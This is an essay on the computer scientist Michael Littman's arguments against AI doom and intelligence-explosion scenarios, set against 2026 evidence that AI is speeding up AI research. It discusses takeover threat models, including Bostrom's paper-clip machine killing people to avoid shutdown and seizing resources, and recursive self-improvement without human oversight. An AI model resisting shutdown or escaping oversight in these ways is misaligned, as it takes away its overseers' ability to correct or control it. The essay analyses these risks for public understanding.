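# Michael Littman on AI existential risk and doom scenarios

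## Who Michael Littman is and the forecasts he has given

Michael Littman is a computer scientist at Brown University who has argued in public since about 2011 that artificial intelligence is very unlikely to destroy humanity. His field is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties for the results of its actions. He told Scallan (2026), in *From teaching machines to teaching people*, that he came to it as a student in the 1980s by writing a program that learned noughts and crosses on his home computer. The game introduced him to a problem the field still works on, which is how a learner that gets feedback only at the end can work out what it should have done at the beginning. *Man + Machine* (Baek, 2025) mentions his prize-winning papers on agents that can see only part of their situation and on several agents learning at once.

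Littman chaired the computer science department at Rutgers University before he moved to Brown in 2012. In 2021 he chaired the panel for that year's report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford-based project that assesses the field every five years. From 2022 to 2025 he headed the AI division of the National Science Foundation, the US agency that funds much academic research, and oversaw about $200 million a year in grants, according to Brown University's *Q&A with Michael Littman* (2025). On 1 July 2025 he became Brown's first associate provost for AI. He also chairs the standing committee for the 2026 AI100 report, according to his official biography, Brown Technology Innovations' *Michael Littman*.

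### The scenario he disputes

Littman thinks the catastrophe that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous in *Superintelligence* (2014) is very unlikely. In this scenario, AI research first makes steady progress until a machine is about as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks, which researchers call artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The machine can then do AI research too, so it improves its own design, and each improved version is better at making the next. This intelligence explosion ends in superintelligence, which Brundage (2015), reviewing the book, describes as a system that vastly exceeds human intelligence in virtually all areas. Finally, the machine outcompetes humanity, and people either die out or permanently lose control of their future, the two outcomes that make up existential risk.

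The second stage does not follow from the first. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, explains in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* that cheaper and more abundant computing power suggests only that machines will overtake people gradually, one ability after another. An explosion also requires a discrete point after which growth becomes very fast and perhaps uncontrollable.

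Bostrom also did not claim that AGI was near. He thought superintelligence was somewhat likely to arrive this century, and most of his book is about what would happen afterwards. So a forecaster who expects AGI to arrive late still has to answer him at the second or third stage.

Bostrom's best-known illustration of the third stage is a machine told to make as many paper clips as possible. People might switch the machine off, which would mean fewer paper clips, so it has a reason to kill them even though it bears them no malice. In Littman's retelling to Baek, it then recycles the iron in their blood and turns the Earth and the nearby part of the solar system into paper clips. The thought experiment is meant to show that a harmless-sounding goal gives a system reasons to resist shutdown and seize resources if the system is capable enough and has no other values to restrain it.

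Littman has joked about this. In his first weeks at the National Science Foundation, he asked DALL-E, an image generator, for a globe made of paper clips and printed the picture for his office wall. It's a good joke but not evidence either way, because DALL-E makes an image on request and stops, whereas Bostrom's machine keeps pursuing its goal, can act in the world and has already passed through the second stage.

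### The numbers

Littman gave numerical estimates in written answers to Alexander Kruel, who questioned 37 experts on AI and related subjects. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* dates the series from 2011 to probably 2012, which is consistent with Littman still being at Rutgers when he replied.

Kruel asked Littman by what years there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of roughly human-level machine intelligence, assuming no global catastrophe. Littman answered 2050, 2062 and 2112. His dates were later than the medians of 2025, 2035 and 2070 that AI Impacts reports for the twenty respondents who gave Kruel all three years.

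Next to the first of his dates, 2050, Littman wrote that he also expected P = NP in that year. P = NP is the conjecture, which most computer scientists think false, that any problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. When readers asked about it, he said he was mostly being cheeky but that the number had a basis. In a standard hard problem called 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to *n* variables satisfies a logical formula of a certain form. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps, but over two or three decades researchers had found methods that need only *c*ⁿ steps, for smaller and smaller values of *c*. Littman had once plotted *c* against time and fitted a straight line, which dropped below 1 in 2050. At that point the number of steps would no longer grow exponentially with *n*, and 3-SAT would no longer be hard.

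He added that he did not put much stake in predicting the future from a graph like that. The graph is a weak basis for prediction because its line tracks progress on one family of algorithms, which is only loosely connected to machine intelligence. Using the graph may also explain why his forecast is so strangely uneven. It rises ten percentage points over the nearly forty years to 2050, forty points in the next twelve years, and another forty over the following half century. The 2062 figure is probably the better guide to what he believed.

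On human extinction from "badly done AI" his answer was "epsilon", the mathematician's symbol for a quantity as small as you like. He attached a condition. He took Kruel to be asking for the probability of extinction *given* that somebody builds badly done AI. The difference matters, because the overall risk is a product:

P(extinction from bad AI) = P(bad AI is built) × P(extinction | bad AI is built)

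Littman's epsilon is only the last term. He was saying that extinction will almost certainly not follow even if people build the thing badly. That is a much stronger claim than saying the left-hand side is tiny, which someone could believe just because they trust engineers to do the job well.

According to AI Impacts, Kruel's usual wording already included the condition "badly done" and defined it as an AGI that can modify itself and that nobody has proved to be non-dangerous. Kruel also asked Littman whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before they attempt AGI. Littman said no, because he did not think it was possible. He pointed out that humans are not provably friendly to one another either, even after thousands of years of practice. If he is right, every self-modifying AGI counts as badly done under Kruel's definition, and his estimate of epsilon must apply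 to all of them.

Littman's answer was not unusual among Kruel's respondents, most of whom seem to have found extinction implausible. Pat Hayes answered zero and called the idea ludicrous, Tim Finin said 0.001, and Peter Gacs said near 1%. Michael Dyer gave a 100% chance that humans would lose their dominance, but treated extinction as a separate matter, to be decided by "our robot masters". Kruel had asked only about extinction, so Littman's epsilon does not cover the permanent loss of control, which existential risk now also includes. Littman gave no figure for that. The closest he came was the remark that if society does collapse, "it'll be because people are being stupid".

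Kruel's remaining probability questions concerned an intelligence explosion. He asked whether a human-level AI could modify itself into something massively superhuman within hours, days or less than five years. Littman again answered epsilon, "essentially zero", because he thinks that intelligence grows by experimenting with the world and not by introspection. Kruel then asked about a human-level AI running at human speed with a very fast internet connection. Littman gave the same answer for superhuman intelligence within days, but allowed 1% for under five years, since five years is at least "enough for some experimentation".

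These figures all assume that a human-level machine already exists, so Littman could be wrong by decades about when AGI arrives and still be right about the explosion. But the figures cover only the first five years after AGI. He gave no estimate for twenty or fifty years after, by which time the gradual overtaking that the Future of Life Institute describes could have produced superintelligence without an explosion. His epsilon for extinction had no time limit, so to defend it he needs a reason to think that people would stay safe alongside machines that became superhuman slowly, in addition to the claim that self-improvement is slow.

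Kruel also asked how AI compared with other threats to human existence. Littman called only human fundamentalism a non-negligible risk. Among risks from science, he most feared high-energy physics experiments, then biological agents, and then, "much lower", information technology such as AI. He did not explain the order.

Littman thought that such surveys reveal more about "the mental state of researchers" than about the future. He had run a similar one among colleagues while teaching at Princeton in 2001. His group demonstrated its learning algorithms on robots, and after every demonstration somebody asked whether this was the first step towards Skynet, the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films. He said this had coloured his replies. His forecast of epsilon therefore partly reflects how tired he was of the Skynet question.

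### Against the forecasts of 2026

Littman does not appear to have published a date or a probability since. His statements point in the same direction but are hard to score as forecasts. Polhemus (2015), in *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science*, quotes him dismissing enslavement or destruction by superintelligent machines as "purely science fiction". Two years later, in *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017), he said that machines as smart as people would probably come at some point. He thought they were very far off, mainly in terms of the conceptual work remaining, and he did not believe that deep neural networks and reinforcement learning could get there without new ideas about how intelligence works. In December 2020, on the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Michael Littman* episode, he listed the existential threat from AI among the few subjects on which it would be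 hard to change his mind.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, estimated in 2011 that human-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, TIME reports. That is 34 years earlier than the even-odds date Littman gave at about the same time. Legg now distinguishes between "minimal AGI" and "full AGI", as The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* explains. He gives minimal AGI, which can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. He expects full AGI, which covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional feats such as new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI. Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, now expects AGI, by which he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, within two to three years, as Kanchwala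 (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

Both men have a commercial interest in the answer, and their definitions of AGI differ slightly from Kruel's, but these definitions don't fully explain the gap between their forecasts and Littman's. Legg's timetable puts full AGI in the early 2030s, and Littman's forecast gives human-level AI less than a 10% chance of arriving by then.

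The recent record favours the early dates. The writer Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of predictions, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have worked well. Todd's result also bears on Littman's 2017 position, because Todd attributes the progress to methods that were already in use when he made his own forecasts, such as training on more data, reinforcement learning and giving models longer to work on a problem. The continued gains from these methods don't prove that they lead all the way to AGI, but one would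 not expect such gains if the field were stuck waiting for new concepts.

Two of Littman's smaller predictions have fared badly. He told Kruel that the last five years before human-level AI would be "pretty boring", like the years between twelve and seventeen in a child's development, because each of the final subsystems would be hard to build and would add little visible improvement. If Legg is roughly right, we are in those years now, and they have not been boring. When the National Science Foundation approached Littman in 2022, he thought that AI's exciting period had peaked in 2016 and that he had missed it, which he now recounts as his own misjudgment.

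He has not moved towards the short timelines, however. In August 2025 he told Brown University that the technology was "still not showing deep insight", despite its broad competence. In October 2026 he told Scallan that AI remained "pretty far" from what animals can do in navigating the world. He accepts that reinforcement learning has worked well in mathematics, where a computer can give the system real feedback by checking its proofs. A robot finding its way around somebody's house has no such automatic check. It must learn from consequences that are slow to collect and full of special cases, and he does not think a warehouse full of practising robots will produce enough of them.

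This partly explains why he and Legg differ. Legg's definitions are about cognitive tasks. Kruel usually asked about science, mathematics, engineering and programming, and his question allowed a machine to be better at some of these than at others. Littman has always judged intelligence by behaviour in the physical world. A system could pass Legg's test, and perhaps Kruel's, and still fail Littman's.

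## Why he rejects a runaway intelligence explosion

Littman published his fullest technical case against the intelligence explosion in Live Science on 28 January 2015, in *'Rise of the Machines' is Not a Likely Future (Op-Ed)*. Earlier that month, the Future of Life Institute released an open letter, signed by many prominent scientists and entrepreneurs, that called for more attention to making AI benefit society. The press covered it with headlines such as "Artificial Intelligence Experts Pledge to Protect Humanity from Machines". Littman was responding to the headlines as much as the letter, and complained that reporters read the phrase "our AI systems must do what we want them to do" as an admission that researchers might be building something uncontrollable.

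Littman accepted the first stage of Bostrom's scenario, steady progress, and called the last a "philosophical romp". He objected to the stage in between, the intelligence explosion, which he said "demonstrably violates what we know of computer science and natural intelligence". To justify "demonstrably", he needs something well established that rules an explosion out, and in the op-ed he offers two candidates, the physics of chips and the theory of computation. He made two further arguments in interviews, one about how machines learn and one about the people who build them.

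### Chips and factories

Littman traced the idea of an intelligence explosion to Moore's law, which he described as the exponential growth of computer speed since the 1950s. He gave two reasons not to assume this growth will continue. Building faster machines takes factories and materials as well as ingenuity, and production costs have also grown exponentially. Quantum physics also limits how fast a transistor can work. Other technologies might get around that limit, but he thought them highly speculative.

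He returned to the cost of chips in December 2020, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Reinforcement Learning and the Future of AI*. He said the cost of developing each new generation doubles as well, so at some point the money runs out. He suspects that most exponential curves are the first half of an S-curve. Attendance at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, was then growing so fast that, on a naive projection, it would soon exceed the population of the Earth. Fridman replied that Moore's law consists of hundreds or thousands of S-curves stacked on top of each other, with a new breakthrough taking over whenever an old one flattens out.

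A more serious problem is that a machine can become more capable without faster chips. The mathematician I. J. Good, who introduced the intelligence explosion in 1965, based it on machines designing better machines, and a better design can be better software. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the arithmetic. She works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems. In her account, a model's capability depends on its "effective compute":

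effective compute = training compute × compute multipliers

Littman's limits apply to training compute. A machine that improves its own design can instead use existing chips to work on compute multipliers, which are improvements in algorithms or architecture that get more out of the same amount of computation. The multipliers presumably have a ceiling too, but nobody can calculate it from the physics of transistors.

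His argument still partly holds, though, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms. If they run short of chips for experiments, progress again depends on the factories that make them.

### Hard problems and good-enough answers

The op-ed's other argument comes from complexity theory, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A yes-or-no problem is in P if some method always solves it in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. A problem is in NP if the evidence for a "yes" answer can be checked that quickly, even if finding the evidence takes much longer. An NP problem is NP-complete if every other NP problem can be quickly translated into it, so a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them. 3-SAT, the problem on Littman's graph, is NP-complete.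 Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-complete problem or proved that none exists.

Littman wrote that most of the computational problems we associate with human intelligence are in this class. If he is right, faster computers help little with them. In the travelling-salesman problem, for example, a salesman wants the shortest round trip through *n* cities. (The yes-or-no version asks whether there is a trip shorter than a given length.) There are (*n* − 1)!/2 possible round trips, since neither the starting city nor the direction of travel matters. Ten cities give 181,440 trips, which a computer that checks a billion trips a second can check in a fifth of a millisecond. Twenty cities give about 6 × 10¹⁶, which would take the same computer nearly two years. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about two more cities in the same time.

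But a good route can be found without checking every trip. One method starts with any route, removes two legs, reconnects the pieces the other way round, and keeps the change if the route gets shorter. It repeats this until no such swap helps. The resulting route is usually within several per cent of the shortest, even with thousands of cities, and more elaborate methods get closer. NP-completeness concerns methods that guarantee the exact answer in every case, so other methods can often still find good answers in ordinary cases.

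People don't find exact answers either, as Littman points out in the next paragraph of the op-ed. "By and large, we cheat," he writes, explaining that we build a cartoonish model of the part of the world that interests us and see how it behaves. This undermines his argument. If human intelligence consists of useful approximations, a machine needs only better approximations to overtake us, and complexity theory gives no reason to think that ours are the best available. Training neural networks also relies on approximation. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that deciding whether a certain network of three nodes can fit its training data perfectly is NP-complete. Developers routinely train vastly larger networks because they accept a good enough fit.

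Littman also chose a bad example when he described factoring large numbers, whose difficulty protects much online cryptography, as NP-complete. Factoring is in NP, but nobody has shown that it is NP-complete, and most theorists doubt it. If someone asks whether a number has a prime factor below some limit, a full list of its prime factors makes either answer, yes or no, quick to check. If both answers to an NP-complete problem could be checked quickly, the same would be true of every problem in NP, which theorists think very unlikely. The error does little to weaken his argument, since he could have named any of thousands of problems that are NP-complete.

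He gave a better version of the argument on the Lex Fridman Podcast, where he said that chess seems to have a finite strategic depth. Programs overtook the best human players, and estimates of their strength now seem to be levelling off, presumably because play is approaching the best possible. Go is deeper but also finite. If research and planning are like this, a self-improving machine would eventually gain less and less from each improvement. That is plausible, but it doesn't help people much if the limit is well above human ability, as it is in chess.

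The op-ed also calls it a "logical impossibility" for computers to simulate reality accurately and faster than reality. This is probably true of a complete simulation, which would have to include the computer running it, but forecasting needs much less detail. Astronomers calculate eclipses centuries ahead mainly from the positions, masses and motions of a few bodies. Weather services calculate next week's weather in hours, on a grid too coarse to contain individual clouds. Their forecasts become useless after about two weeks because small errors grow. Some things will therefore stay unpredictable for any machine, but a machine that competes with people only has to predict better than they do.

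### Experiment and introspection

Littman's stronger argument is about learning. He told Kruel in about 2011 that intelligence grows by experiment, not by introspection. He added that a model of the world is good for proposing solutions but not for finding out whether they work. A machine redesigning itself could therefore think of improvements very quickly, but it would still have to wait for the test results.

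Littman gave no formula, but computer scientists have a standard one for this sort of bottleneck, Amdahl's law. If thinking takes up a fraction *p* of research time and waiting for results takes up the rest, then thinking *s* times faster speeds up the whole process by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

When *p* is one half, even infinitely fast thought only doubles the pace.

Rich Sutton, a reinforcement learning pioneer who Littman says shares his interest in how animals make decisions, holds a similar view. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and Khurram Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so a learner must keep updating its approximations. Sutton does not treat this as a reason to expect little from AI, and he and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own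 experience.

Littman was still making the argument in October 2026, when he explained to Scallan what he means by feedback. If a system answers "seven" to a problem, something good has to follow if seven is right and something bad if it is wrong, and the system has to adjust. Proof checking provides this in mathematics, but for a robot in somebody's house, he said, "we're very far behind". Current methods need data on almost every possibility before they make reasonable decisions, and he called the amount "exhausting". He sees in them none of the creative leaps that animals make.

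Littman's argument narrowed from one about intelligence in general in 2011 to one that depended, by 2026, on how easily a system can get feedback. AI research is an awkward case for this argument because its feedback is fairly easy to get. A typical experiment is a training run followed by a test, all done in a data centre, and it produces a score. That is slower and more expensive than checking a proof, but it is much closer to checking a proof than to learning the layout of a stranger's kitchen. An intelligence explosion would start with AI research, so Littman could be right about tasks like the kitchen one and still be wrong about an explosion.

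His record on language models is mixed in the same way. In 2020 he said that systems like OpenAI's GPT-3 were "fundamentally limited" because they learned from people's writing without anyone pushing back. He thought they would have to argue with us and lose a few times. He was right that they needed feedback. Developers now train models on text and then use reinforcement learning, which *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains teaches them to solve science problems and write code, among other things. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text. Their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. But Littman expected the feedback to come from conversation with people, which is slower than automated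 feedback from a proof checker.

### The Boeing 747

Littman's remaining argument is that sophisticated machines will not appear suddenly, because people have to build them. Opponents of evolution sometimes say that a random set of parts could never assemble itself into a Boeing 747. Littman told Fridman that 747s obviously do get built, because people build them. He expects people to build machines that can cope with the world in a sophisticated way, too. Nobody knows how to make one yet, and he thinks that in finding out, people will learn a great deal about how to control and shape it, so they will be prepared. He conceded that it would be "really scary" if one could switch on a deep network, give it enough computing power and wait, because then people would not be involved at all. But he said this "feels like it is against the laws of physics", and that such systems need help to get over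 a "wall of complexity".

Fridman objected that twenty years is sudden on the scale of human history. Nuclear weapons arrived about that fast, and people came close to destroying themselves before learning to live with them. Littman agreed that we "could have knocked ourselves out".

The success of scaling is a bigger problem for the argument. Developers have made language models far more capable largely by training bigger networks on more data, which is close to the case that Littman said would scare him. In Digital Disruption's *This Is Why Everything You Know About AI Is Wrong*, a 2025 interview, he recalls asking the man who first taught him machine learning why their class had not seen it coming. They had known that a program that predicted the next word accurately enough could, in principle, sound intelligent. "We just didn't believe it," his teacher replied. They had never had enough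 data or computing power to see what would happen, and Littman concluded that they had been "thinking too small".

In the same interview, he still doubted that building bigger machines would be enough for AGI. He thought developers would more likely fall well short because they don't know the terrain. But he allowed that they might create AGI by accident, which the 747 argument was supposed to rule out.

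People choose the data for AI systems, design the training and fix what goes wrong, but they can build a system that works without understanding it. Littman told Scallan that neural networks had not made the old problems of reinforcement learning "better understood", only "more solved in a practical sense". Boeing's engineers, by contrast, can say what each part of a 747 is for. If AI developers can solve a problem without understanding the solution, Littman loses his main reason for expecting them to be able to control what they build.

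### What METR found in 2026

The best evidence on whether AI can speed up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal performance data, computing and staffing records and employee surveys, and interviewed about fifteen staff. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

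Cotra works out how much faster the researchers themselves must have become. If training compute grows at its old rate, the compute multipliers have to grow perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. She widens this to between two and three times to allow for uncertainty. She then assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

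If experiment compute stays the same, making two to three times as many discoveries takes four to nine times as much labour. The easy ideas also run out sooner, so her final guess is about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold gain.

Cotra finds this alarming. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But her figures also partly support Littman, since ten times the labour has produced only twice the progress. Experiments and hardware hold research back, but less than a strict reading of his argument would suggest.

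In an intelligence explosion, each doubling of AI capability takes less time than the one before. If the first takes twelve months, the next six, the next three and so on, an endless series of doublings would fit into two years. If they instead take twelve months, then fifteen, then nineteen, progress is slowing down even though AI is still helping with the research. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating without more computing power. The doubling so far rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, because it happened without faster growth in compute. A shortage of compute for experiments could still slow progress later. Even without an explosion, Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster, and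 he thinks that alone is more than society can handle.

The doubling is uncertain. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests a cause other than AI assistants in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that has run since 2024. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it began to train models to reason by reinforcement learning, and nobody credited AI assistants for that. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled about a year later, perhaps from the same one-off gain. METR had reasons for crediting AI instead, but outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted evidence included the analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz (2026)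 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR's other piece of evidence concerns OpenAI. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before any reinforcement learning. For a text of *N* tokens (words or parts of words), it is

loss = −(1/*N*) Σ log *P*(token | the tokens before it)

so a model that gives the right next token a higher probability has a lower loss. OpenAI published this figure for thirteen models, tested on its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This shows that pretraining sped up, but not that AI was the reason. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two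 years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research all at once. With only a few months of data since the change, a burst of that sort would look much like the start of a lasting trend.

The evidence makes it likely that a feedback loop already exists in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. This counts against Littman's view that a machine gains nothing from introspection, at least for research whose experiments run on computers. It does not refute what he says about robots, because most of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where he already accepts that feedback works. No one has observed a runaway without people, and human researchers still lead the work at Anthropic. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates that the company's model Claude will lead it by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year.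 In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The 747 argument is weaker, because faster research leaves the builders less time to learn how to control each new system. Some of them now doubt that they will learn in time unless they deliberately slow down. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", given how uncertain researchers are about alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. He also describes a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, his counterpart at OpenAI, that laboratories agree on limits to capability and cross each one only when they can understand and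 monitor their systems well enough. The laboratories would not need that rule if Littman were right that people learn to control such machines as they build them.

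## The harms he takes seriously and how his message changed after ChatGPT

In his 2015 op-ed attacking the idea of an intelligence explosion, Littman listed a few dangers that he did take seriously. Trading algorithms could crash the economy, and power grids could overreact to fluctuations and cut off electricity to many people. He also worried that biases in universities and industry kept under-represented minorities from helping to steer the technology. He wanted these concerns to be central to how people develop and use AI.

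A mild version of the first danger had already occurred. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones share index fell to nearly 1,000 points below the previous day's close, a loss of about 9%, and recovered much of it within half an hour. US regulators blamed a good part of the fall on a program that a fund manager was using to sell futures contracts. The manager had set it to keep its sales at 9% of recent trading volume, with no limit on price or time. Volume rose as other traders rushed to buy and sell, so the program sold faster while the price was falling. Then an automatic safeguard at the exchange halted trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

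The program followed its instructions perfectly and still did something its user didn't want. Littman had complained that the press read too much into the open letter's phrase "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", but his own example shows why someone would write that. The example is a small, real case of the problem that Bostrom's paper-clip machine exaggerates. The big difference is that the trading program could not resist a five-second halt.

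### A reply to Elon Musk

On 15 July 2017 Elon Musk told a meeting of US governors that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization" (Morris, 2017, *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'*). Musk wanted governments to regulate it quickly, arguing that it might be too late if they waited until AI started harming people. Live Science's article on the speech, *Elon Musk*, cited Littman as a scientist who was not convinced.

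The governors were meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, where Littman lives. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020, he recalled writing an op-ed in response to Musk. As he remembered it, the op-ed was mostly about how Musk thinks. Littman said Musk believes in the power of ideas, so if he has a good enough idea for getting into space, he expects to get there. Someone who thinks that way will naturally see an impressive AI demonstration and imagine it taken to the limit, where it kills everyone, but Littman said "that doesn't mean it's true".

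He is right that it doesn't, but this only explains why Musk might believe the warning whether or not it is correct. One could explain away Littman's view the same way, since he admitted to Kruel that years of questions about Skynet had influenced his answers. Musk's point about timing deserves a better reply. Littman expects people to learn how to control AI as they build it, by making mistakes and fixing them. That worked after the 2010 crash, when regulators introduced new rules for halting trade in individual shares, but it works only if people survive the first serious mistake.

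Eleven weeks after Musk's speech, on 30 September, Littman gave a TEDx talk in the same city (Brown University Humanity Centered Robotics Initiative, *Michael Littman at TEDxProvidence*, 2017). In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Be Realistic About AI*, Littman (2017) told the audience that AI was already part of their everyday lives in ways they might not realise, and discussed some myths and concerns. The title plays on the subtitle of the film *Dr. Strangelove*, *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bomb*. The film ends with an automatic weapon that nobody can switch off, which makes it an odd reference for a reassuring talk.

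### Social media

Littman's bleakest prediction is about social media. In the 2020 podcast, Fridman suggested that simple recommendation algorithms might already be steering what whole societies think through many small interactions. Littman replied that he believed social media had the power "to screw us up royally", but also to do good. He thought that people then finishing college, who had been in middle school when social media took off, might be "really damaged" in ways nobody yet understood. He said they would also have to work out how to keep the benefits, and that if they failed, "we're going to destroy society".

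Researchers disagree about how much damage there has been. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found in 2019 that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' well-being in three large surveys. Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge, who think the harm is serious, reply that such averages hide larger effects on girls who use social media heavily. Even the outcome Littman feared would be an existential catastrophe only if society never recovered.

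His account of social media is also hard to reconcile with his claim, a few minutes earlier, that people will be ready for sophisticated AI because they will have learned so much while building it. Littman said that social media "almost got dropped on top of us" and that we are now trying, as a culture, to cope. Yet engineers built the recommendation algorithms on purpose and tested them constantly. They had learned how to hold people's attention, but little about how this would affect a thirteen-year-old.

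He still trusts people to muddle through. When he trains a reinforcement learning agent on a video game, it masters the first level and then has to start learning again on the second. But he said humanity somehow keeps "leveling up", though not always elegantly. He admitted that he does not understand what makes people so robust, which makes it hard to know how large a shock they can take.

### The 2021 report

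The following year Littman chaired the AI100 panel that wrote *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*. Peter Stone, who then chaired the standing committee overseeing the panel, told Brown University (2021) that he expected later panels to return to the same questions every five years. One of those questions is what the most pressing dangers of AI are.

The panel's answer has four parts. The first is "techno-solutionism", the habit of treating AI as a cure for social problems when it is only a tool. An automated benefits system, for example, can become rigid and turn away people whose circumstances don't fit its categories. The panel also warns against letting statistical predictions, which repeat the biases in past records, decide how courts and police treat individuals. The other two parts are disinformation that undermines democracy and discrimination in medicine.

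Superintelligence is not among the four, but the panel wrote in the introduction to its answer that losing meaningful control of AI systems becomes more worrying as they grow more capable and society relies on them more. It pointed to research on systems that depend less on explicit objectives, which people easily get wrong. The first AI100 panel, in 2016, had found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind.

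A panel of seventeen people wrote these words, so they can't be read as Littman's own opinion, but the emphasis fits his. Stanford HAI's *The latest chapter in a 100-year study says AI's promises and perils*, from the Stanford institute that houses AI100, stresses everyday applications and the ways people abuse them. The Brown Daily Herald's *AI100 report hones in on latest social, ethical issues around artificial intelligence* (2021) highlighted the panel's view that people and machines have different forms of intelligence, which makes it harder to place both on a single scale and ask when one will pass the other.

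### In government

Littman was already at the National Science Foundation when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2023 the White House published an update of the national plan for AI research, which he had helped to lead. The plan lists existential risk from self-modifying AGI among the remaining long-term risks. Many agencies contributed to the plan, so this does not show that Littman had changed his mind.

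That spring, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause giant AI experiments, and a separate one-sentence statement called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Littman does not appear to have commented publicly on either document in 2023 or 2024. He was a federal official at the time, and his views can't be inferred from his silence.

### Chimpanzees and playfulness

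By 2025 Littman was talking about doom quite differently. Geoff Nielson, the host of Digital Disruption, asked him whether an AI takeover was so far from reality that discussing it was irrational. "I definitely don't want to call it irrational," Littman answered, adding that some very close colleagues work on the problem.

He then laid out their argument. Humans are arguably not much more intelligent than chimpanzees, but chimpanzees would go extinct if people stopped caring about them. A small advantage in intelligence is enough to control another species' future, so if machines outthink us, and perhaps become something we don't fully understand, we could lose control of our own. Littman accepted that this was possible in principle but did not think people should get "very worked up" about it.

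This version of the argument is harder for him to answer than the one he attacked in his 2015 op-ed. There he objected to the idea of an intelligence explosion, which the chimpanzee comparison doesn't require. Machines that became somewhat smarter than people over thirty years could leave us in the same position as machines that did so over a weekend. An obvious weakness of the comparison is that chimpanzees did not design humans or choose what humans learned. But designing the machines helps us only if we can reliably give them the aims we intend.

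Littman gave Nielson a different reason for calm. In 2016 he had attended a workshop at New York University on the dangers of AI. He had the impression that many of the people promoting the existential threat were "overplaying their hand" and knew it. He said they presented the threat as imminent to get attention for it, but when he talked to them in detail they weren't sure.

Littman's complaint is fair if they exaggerated how close the danger was. But he named nobody, and he was describing private conversations from about nine years earlier. Also, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% should sound unsure when questioned, and might still think the problem deserves far more attention than it gets.

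He also thought that frightening people was bad for the research. He argued that "fear is not a good motivator for creativity" when you want the best minds to solve a hard problem, and that playfulness is a better state of mind for conceptual breakthroughs. Some evidence supports this. In 2008 Matthijs Baas, Carsten De Dreu and Bernard Nijstad combined 25 years of studies on mood and creativity and found that people in a good mood were slightly more creative than people in a neutral one, while fear and anxiety were associated with less flexible thinking.

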